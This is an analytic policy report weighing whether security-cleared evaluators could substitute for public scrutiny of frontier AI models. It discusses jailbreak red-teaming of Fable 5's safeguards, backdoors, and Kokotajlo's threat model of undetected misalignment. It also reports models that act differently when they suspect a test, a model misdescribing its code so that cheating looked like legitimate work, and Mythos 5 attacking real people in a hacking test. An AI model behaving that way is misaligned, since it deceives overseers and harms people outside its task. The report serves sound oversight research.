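# Could Security-Cleared Evaluators and Red Teams Replace Public Access to Frontier AI Models?

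## What a secret AI program would close off and who would look instead

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Private companies build them, and most reach the public, so anyone can open an account, ask whatever they like and publish the answers. A *secret program* is a government-run or government-controlled project whose frontier models and results are classified. It would close off *public access*, meaning the use of a model by people the developer has not selected, whether through a product, a programming interface or published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and alter). Defenders of secrecy usually reply that people with security clearances would test the models instead.

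Calls for such a program go back at least to 2024. That June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a manifesto predicting that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might arrive before the end of the decade and that Washington would then consider locking down the laboratories or nationalizing the work. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) draw on more than 100 interviews to work out how the government might run one. Much of their case for secrecy concerns theft. Laboratory insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and they judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory. They also expect the technology to work as a weapon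 and to give whoever controls it first a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, so a leak would both arm China and erase the American lead. The evidence for the thefts is largely anonymous testimony, but the concern would remain even if some details were wrong. Harris and Harris also list loss of control over the AI among the project's central problems and want robust oversight, so a secret program would still need testing, though secrecy would change who could do it.

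### Who examines frontier models now

The developer's own staff see the most, including the weights, the training records and versions of the model without *safeguards*, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers also bring in outside testing organizations, usually under contract and often before release. Senator Ted Budd noted in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials that leading laboratories do so consistently. The main government testers are CAISI, a small center in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

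Most other examiners rely on public access. Academics run experiments through the programming interface, or download open-weight models and study their internals on their own machines. Bug hunters look for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, sometimes for a bounty and sometimes for fun. Ordinary users, without meaning to test models, put them into situations that no test designer thought of and complain when something goes wrong.

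A secret program would shut out academics, bug hunters and users, except for the few it chose to admit. It would keep its own staff, and it could also keep outside organizations and government testers from other agencies, provided that their people held clearances and the program separately admitted them.

### Why a clearance is not enough

Executive Order 13526 sets three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A *security clearance* is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Getting one takes time, which limits how quickly a program can add testers.

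Holding a security clearance does not entitle anyone to see specific information. According to the IT Law Wiki, the general rule is that a person must show the agency head that they are eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a *need to know*, which means they see only the information their task requires. Agencies also set up *compartments*, closed subsets of classified information that require separate approval even for people with the right clearance.

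Suppose a virologist at a national laboratory holds a Top Secret clearance and has worked on defense against biological weapons for twenty years. The program trains a new model and puts it in a compartment, so her clearance alone does not give her access. The program's managers then approve her for the compartment so that she can find out whether the model would help somebody grow a dangerous pathogen. She can now question the model about pathogens from a terminal in a secure room. She is still not allowed to see the training records, the results of the hacking tests, or a colleague's finding that the model answers more cautiously when it appears to recognize a test. That finding could undermine her results, and under need-to-know rules she might never learn that it exists.

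So a promise that "cleared experts will test the model" guarantees little until someone specifies which compartments the experts may enter and how broadly their task is defined. These rules can change. Presidents set most of them by executive order, and Congress legislates on some aspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Agencies can already waive need to know for historical researchers and some former officials, so a standing waiver for evaluators would have some precedent, though historians mostly want old files and evaluators would want access to the newest systems.

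### The three proposed substitutes

One proposal is to give security clearances to *third-party evaluators*, who belong neither to the developer nor to the agency that runs the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out a concrete version that uses federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately operated, publicly funded bodies that work mainly for a sponsoring agency. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. Federal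 agencies would still make the final decision.

The Federation designed this for commercial models, and the argument about money does not apply well to a secret program. If the Defense Department both sponsored the center and ran the program, the center would be assessing its own sponsor's work. It might still do that honestly, but it would be hard to call it a third party.

Another proposal relies on scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes the labs as best known for developing the atomic bomb and still central to the US nuclear deterrent. The government is pushing them to work with frontier AI companies under the 2025 AI Action Plan and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Their scientists are attractive as testers because judging a model's advice on a nuclear device takes someone who knows the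 right answer, and that person almost certainly holds a clearance already. But this expertise gives them no special advantage in judging whether a model deceives its operators.

The last substitute is a *red team* inside the program, a group told to attack a system or provoke failures so that others can fix them. Such a team could work with the model every day, from early in training, and could see internals that no outsider gets to see. It would also share a boss with the people whose work it was attacking. When "red teaming" is offered as a safeguard, it matters what the team attacks, because the term also covers using a model to attack other systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, has used a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,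 top official says* (2026). Such tests may reveal a good deal about what the model can do to a network but little about whether the model itself is safe.

### The nearest existing arrangement

Parts of this machinery already exist for commercial models. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though this report uses the older name, CAISI, from here on. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a presidential order from around the same time to replace the words "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British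 counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

CAISI works by agreement with five developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement does not give the number of evaluations done before release or in classified settings, or how long any of them lasted.

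Two features of the agreements matter for a secret program. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do instead of what its safeguards allow. A member of the public using the finished product cannot do this. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mission as leading *unclassified* evaluations and coordinating with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

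Much of that coordination runs through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to DataGuidance's summary of the announcement. Ten national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest, had joined by the end of that year, PNNL (2024) reported. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. So laboratory staff, the second of the proposed substitutes, already take part in government testing of frontier models. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which limits what the public can learn from that testing.

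### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump classified part of this work through an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three of its provisions matter here.

- Agencies including the NSA must develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which in practice means how much help a model would be to a hacker, and must set a threshold on it.
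- The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The NSA thus has a hand in both writing the standard and applying it, which critics dislike.
- Developers may, if they choose, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

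The order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing or preclearance system, but participation is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Officials share the result with developers only "as appropriate".

In August the White House finished the framework that puts the order into effect and declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended the meeting on it, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with the text. The framework covers only closed models. During the review the government would hold models in high-security environments,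 limit which employees could access them, and keep detailed logs of that access. Officials from several offices would take part. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that any company had yet supplied one through the program.

This is the closest thing to cleared scrutiny of frontier AI that the United States has acknowledged, but unlike models in a secret program, these are meant for release. Officials asked companies for versions as close to the public release as possible, according to Axios. If the NSA's testers miss something in their 30 days, trusted partners may find it the following month, and customers, academics and bug hunters may find it after that. In a secret program, only cleared testers would examine the model, and the government would be testing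 its own product.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview came nearer to that situation. The company withheld the model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) found that only some agencies could use it. The NSA and CAISI had access, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, did not. British intelligence officials said they had access through UK AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Access was this uneven even though a private company owned the model and the public knew it existed. Compartments would give officials more reasons to keep one another out.

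### What "comparable" has to mean

Whether cleared testers could replace public access depends on which purpose of testing is considered. Testing is meant to find flaws, get them fixed, and warn the people they endanger. A cleared team might find flaws as well as the public does but be much worse at warning anyone. It might also be better at getting flaws fixed, if it reports directly to an official who can halt a training run.

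The kind of risk matters at least as much. Where the relevant knowledge is secret, as with nuclear weapons, cleared testers probably start ahead of the public. They are less well placed to find jailbreaks, because it helps to have many people trying odd ideas. Harm to ordinary users is largely absent if only the government uses the model, but would return if the government later used it on the public's tax returns or benefit claims. Misalignment, where a model pursues ends that its operators did not intend, could matter a great deal in a secret program, but present arrangements give it little prominence. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures cyber capabilities. CAISI names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it focuses on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in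 federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, toward security against outside threats. A presidential memorandum accompanying the order does say that AI systems adopted for national security should be "steerable, and controllable", but meeting that standard still requires testing.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because public access varies from model to model. Published weights allow far more scrutiny than a chat window does, and the public got no access at all to a model like Mythos Preview. If a company would have withheld the secret program's model anyway, secrecy closes off less scrutiny than it first seems to. For most frontier models, the fair baseline is the scrutiny a closed commercial model gets today, which is testing by the developer and government, followed by open use through a product and a programming interface. The question is then whether, for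 a given model and kind of harm, cleared evaluators would find about as many of the serious flaws as all those testers and users together, about as early and with as much effect on what the developer does.

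## What public access finds and does

Finding flaws, getting them fixed and warning people are broad aims. Anyone who has to replace public access needs to know more exactly how it serves them, because a cleared team may cover one part of the work well and miss another completely. Public access does seven things:

1. It lets very many people try very many things.
2. It produces ordinary use, which a model does not take for a test.
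3. It attracts expertise that nobody thought to recruit.
4. It lets outsiders replicate the developer's claims.
5. It supports independent research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
6. It puts public pressure on the developer to fix what people find.
7. It gives citizens and legislators evidence on which to judge the project.

### Scale and ordinary use

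OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often this happened in real conversations. The rate for a later model, GPT-5.4, was about 35 per 100,000 replies, so a tester who tried 300 prompts would probably not see it. Worse failures may be much rarer. A secret program that ran thousands of copies of its model would still need testing as broad as public use, because rare failures would happen regularly at that scale. Automated testing, in which one model writes prompts and another grades the replies, can supply the volume but probably less variety, because all the prompts come from the ideas of a few designers.

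Ordinary use can reveal problems even on a small scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access, and built new tests from what it had learned. No member of the public took part, so a secret program could get some of the same benefit from its own staff. However, engineers and intelligence analysts use a model for fewer purposes than the public does.

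Williams and colleagues tested a way to learn more from such use. They took old conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehavior. The frequency of some kind of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. The method also made one very large error, forecasting only a twentieth of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking.

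A secret program could do this with its own logs. In the closest precedent, the same researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a model imitating the responses of outside tools. Another model, shown each real session alongside its replay, did no better than chance at picking the real one. Public chatbot logs produce less accurate forecasts. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private logs. Conversations in a program that designs weapons or breaks into networks would differ from WildChat far more than ChatGPT conversations do.

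### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of the runs in one UK AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings the institute published in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's own account, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

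A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it might also wonder during real work. Williams and colleagues compared tests with real use for an older model, GPT-5.2. It reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on one set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. When they asked the model outright to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It labeled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real use.

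Counting how often models write that they suspect a test will probably become less useful, because a model that can reason at length without writing it down can also suspect a test without writing that down. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found GPT-5.6 voicing this suspicion in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may just have written less about it. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

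Developers can instead look in a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an outsider's review of the published results, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

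*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line added, Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, went from cheating in 34% of runs to 7%. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something close to the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the evaluation than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, raising its success when the stated purpose was right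 and lowering it when the purpose was wrong. Peralice's added line hinted at the purpose, which may be why it worked.

A model can also become more dangerous when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

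So a cleared tester needs to see how a model behaves both in tests and in real use, and cannot just assume that it behaves somewhat worse in real use and add a margin. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the difference only because OpenAI's models had real users and the researchers had the records. A secret model used only by testers would provide no such records. If program staff also used it, their logs would make the comparison possible, but need-to-know rules may keep testers from seeing them. Even with good access, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

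### Research, replication and uninvited experts

Peralice's experiment, which took a couple of days, is a fair example of the independent research that public access allows. Fable 5.2 at first seemed to cheat hardly at all in most of the test environments, and peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code, which made some of its cheating look like legitimate work.

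A secret program needs this research at least as much as a company does. The obvious substitute is an *embedded assessment*, in which independent testers get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research announced one in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying training and internal use as well as tests. The team can study things that peralice could not, but it has only six people, and its access has agreed limits.

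Researchers can also do some of the research publicly on other models. Bharadwaj, writing on the Alignment Forum, describes work by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire on open-weight models. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in the newer models' outputs, and this makes those models look safer than they are. A cleared team could use that result without revealing anything about the program's model to outsiders, but it would have to check that the result also applied to that model.

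Expertise from people nobody thought to ask is harder to replace. Peralice's post originally had a title calling Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but after a reader named Tim Hua left a comment, peralice became less sure and changed the title. The correction was small, but nobody had to know in advance to ask Hua. The staff of a cleared program can recruit virologists because they already know to worry about viruses. When the model does something that none of them understands, the person who would recognize the behavior may have no clearance and no way of learning that it happened. The staff could publish a description with the secrets removed, or reproduce the behavior in an open-weight model, and ask for ideas, but only about behavior they have already noticed.

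Replication by outsiders catches errors in a developer's own account, sometimes before the outsiders have begun their work. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its staff might not have found the missed batch if METR had asked only for a summary. Replication is just as necessary in a secret program, and cleared third-party evaluators could supply it, provided that they get the raw records.

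### Pressure and public evidence

In August, UK AISI publicly disclosed its own July incident. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. In October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. It might have done the same work privately, but because it had made the commitment in public, anyone could ask in October whether it had followed through. AISI, a government body, did all this without releasing a model's weights.

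In a secret program, the pressure would have to come from someone with power over the managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would authorize to approve or reject key decisions, including the training of new models. Such a board could be stronger than public pressure, since angry users cannot stop a training run. But if the board were weak or friendly with the managers, it could fail without anyone outside noticing.

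Public evidence lets outsiders dispute the decisions of the people running a project. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its own risk thresholds for AI autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If the program had been secret, Mowshowitz would not have known the threshold existed. Because the dispute is public, a legislator can read both sides and call both as witnesses.

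Cleared legislators and government auditors could do some of this judging, though the precedents are mixed. In 2001 a senior official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that it had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. For citizens the best substitute is an unclassified summary, such as UK AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute reported that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Readers learn something from such a summary, but they have to trust the institute's numbers.

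### What shrinks and what grows

A secret program has no public users, so it can mostly stop looking for consumer harms. It also faces less risk from outsiders jailbreaking the model, but no less from spies or disloyal staff.

Hidden objectives and backdoors matter more. A hidden objective is an aim that the model pursues without revealing it. A backdoor is a concealed trigger, such as a particular phrase, that switches the model to different behavior. Either could arise unnoticed, or someone could plant it. A secret government model might run inside military networks, where a backdoor would be very useful to anyone who knew the trigger. The person who planted it might also be senior enough to influence which tests the cleared evaluators run. Clearances help keep foreign agents out of the program, but they do much less to stop a manager who is authorized to work there.

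### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, built a broader argument on similar worries in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He had once thought that openness would worsen the race between developers, and changed his mind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI this decade. He means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.
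2. Its developer will keep it secret for some months by default. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier capabilities already exist for about three to nine months before the public hears of them. He expects leaders to stretch that gap, because they fear a backlash, faster rivals and a shutdown.
3. Secrecy leaves a few dozen people to check whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to make the big decisions. The White House will hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each one might leak.
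4. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A hurried project will probably produce a few of these, and a single one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions.
5. The likeliest result is therefore a misaligned AGI that the small group believes to be aligned.
6. If the AGI is aligned after all, the same few people hold unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, or they might only ask it how to avoid standing trial for earlier recklessness.
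7. Secrecy buys little in return. Rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and China will find out. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wants developers to publish their internal capability scores and a *safety case*, a document arguing that the project is not endangering the public. Employees could criticize the safety case without prior vetting. He also wants at least ten thousand external researchers to have heavily monitored access to every model the developer still uses internally, while the developer keeps the weights secure. He expects these policies to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Going from a few dozen researchers to ten thousand would be a few hundredfold increase, which is within that range, but he does not show how he reached the estimate. He says he is less sure of his policies than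 of the argument behind them.

He was writing mainly about companies keeping a secret with the White House's knowledge, but most of the argument also applies to a government program. The step to the fifth premise is the weakest. In a footnote he gives rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and include two types that his list never defines, so they are not very reliable.

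Cleared evaluators directly address the third premise because adding them enlarges the group without telling the public, though they would have to be numerous and willing to disagree with the managers. They do not address the sixth, since they would normally report to the people whose power worries him. The ten thousand researchers would mostly be running tests, so a model that behaves differently in tests could mislead all of them in the same way. They would supply breadth, replication, research and some unexpected expertise, but not much ordinary use.

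### What secrecy protects

Disclosure could speed up rivals. Capability scores show which lines of research have worked, and they help competitors raise money. Competitors could also train their own models on answers from a published interface. Kokotajlo replies that China will get most of this by spying, and that safety arguments do not help anyone develop AI faster. His reply is weaker for other American companies, which are presumably worse at spying than a state, although a government program might have absorbed most of them. He concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner. Monitoring ten thousand researchers would limit misuse, but a red-teamer's request for help with a pathogen looks much like a terrorist's.

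Theft of the weights is also a serious danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that keeping them from determined states may be impossible without government help. This is a good reason for the government to guard the weights. Researchers who send questions through an interface would never hold the weights, so the risk of theft is a weaker reason to shut them out, though every new connection gives an intruder another way in.

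*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), a political science paper, offers a defense of secrecy. It models a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who would take some of the blame if it went wrong. In an open agency, the manager has to approve even a pilot study, and refuses. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, at greater personal risk, and ask for approval once there is evidence that the idea works. In the model, the manager prefers not to monitor the researcher, even if monitoring is free and perfect and the two want exactly the same things. Joseph and Poznansky think this helped produce CORONA, the first US reconnaissance satellite program. They also apply the model to MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control.

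An AI program might benefit in the same way, such as by trying an unpopular approach to alignment that a public agency would never fund. But the benefit comes at the pilot stage, and nothing in the model justifies keeping evaluators away from a finished system that is about to receive real permissions. The model also predicts that managers in a secret program will sometimes choose to remain uninformed, so evaluators may never be brought in if only the managers can invite them.

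### Functions and substitutes

| Function of public access | Does a secret program need it? | Most plausible substitute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people trying many things | Yes, especially if many copies run | Automated testing, plus many cleared testers with open-ended tasks | Variety of ideas |
| Ordinary use | Yes | Logs of the program's own use, replayed through each new model | Situations that staff never create |
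| Expertise nobody thought to recruit | Yes, for unfamiliar behavior | Unclassified descriptions of puzzles, or copies of them in open-weight models | Help with problems that nobody inside has noticed |
| Replication of claims | Yes | Cleared third-party evaluators with the raw records | Outsiders who can check the evaluators |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Yes, more than for a public model, because of hidden objectives and backdoors | Embedded researchers with access to the weights, plus open research on other models | Numbers, and freedom to choose the question |
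| Pressure to fix flaws | Yes, though for fewer consumer harms | A board or official with the power to halt training | Any outside sign that managers ignored a finding |
| Evidence for citizens and legislators | Yes | Cleared legislators and auditors, plus unclassified summaries | Evidence that citizens can check for themselves |

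## Systems examined both by cleared testers and by outsiders

Nobody has given the same model to a cleared team and to the public and counted what each found. The closest evidence comes from systems that a small group tested in private and that outsiders examined later or separately. Only one of the four cases below, a cipher from the 1990s, definitely involved testers who needed security clearances. In the others, the private testers were government institutes, contractors or the developer's own staff. These testers are an imperfect substitute for a cleared team, but they had some of the same problems, including small numbers and little time.

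### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time, with extra safeguards so the public could use it. The most important safeguards against hacking were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anyone who got past them might be able to use the kind of hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

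Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes some of this work but does not name any US government tester in its account of attacks on the hacking safeguards. Several of the outside testers attacked Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

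| Tester | Target | Effort | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | One that worked on single questions, later extended to parts of longer tasks |
| Public bounty hunters | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two, each for a single task |
| Vetted bounty hunters | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
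| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, and about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | One that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, and several for simpler tasks, but none universal |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | None |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Harmful single questions, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | None |

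UK AISI's red team got further in a few days than the public bounty hunters did in about 1,000 hours. This is good evidence for small expert teams, but the comparison is uneven because the bounty hunters attacked a different model and had no API access, which prevented them from running highly automated attacks. With better access, some might have got much further.

The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single questions, but UK AISI, working on the same launch safeguards, had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. A program that had hired only the partner could have honestly told its overseers that testers found no way past the safeguards. To judge that report, the overseers would need to know what the testers had tried and, ideally, how the same testers had done against other systems.

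UK AISI had not finished testing Fable when Anthropic released it. It called its findings interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against using the time it had needed to compare the strength of Fable's safeguards with that of other models' safeguards. It was still trying to get the model reliably through a complete long task. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

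On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found another way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, without explaining the threat. Early that evening it sent an export-control order barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

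Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sources told Axios that the administration believed Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An official said other companies' models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source complained about Anthropic's attitude and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

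*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had got past a safeguard but had not reached anything that only Mythos could do.

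Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other people could check it, because the weaker models were available and Anthropic shared the Amazon report with at least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The government published no technical evidence for its own view. Officials may still have been right to worry that a worse jailbreak would follow, but Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious this one was.

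But Anthropic went too far in its June 12 statement by describing the jailbreaks disclosed to it as either benign or minor. UK AISI had reported extracting answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and sometimes getting the model to take several steps of a malicious task. Those results are hard to call minor, even though they fell well short of a complete attack.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The public has only Anthropic's account of that finding. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly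 told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

UK AISI had broken the safeguards before release and, judging by the published descriptions, had got at least as far as Amazon did, so I don't think the public caught something government testers had missed. The Amazon researchers were professionals rather than ordinary users, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a partner in its restricted-access program for Mythos. SecurityWeek reported that someone else claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic disputed it.

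The outsiders mostly changed what happened after a finding. UK AISI's finding went into a long public document, and the release went ahead. Amazon's finding reached the White House by telephone, in part from Amazon's chief executive, and the model was offline about a day later. Neither response seems proportionate to the seriousness of the finding. A secret program with excellent testers could respond just as erratically if nobody had agreed beforehand on how to judge a jailbreak and whom to tell.

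### GPT-5.5

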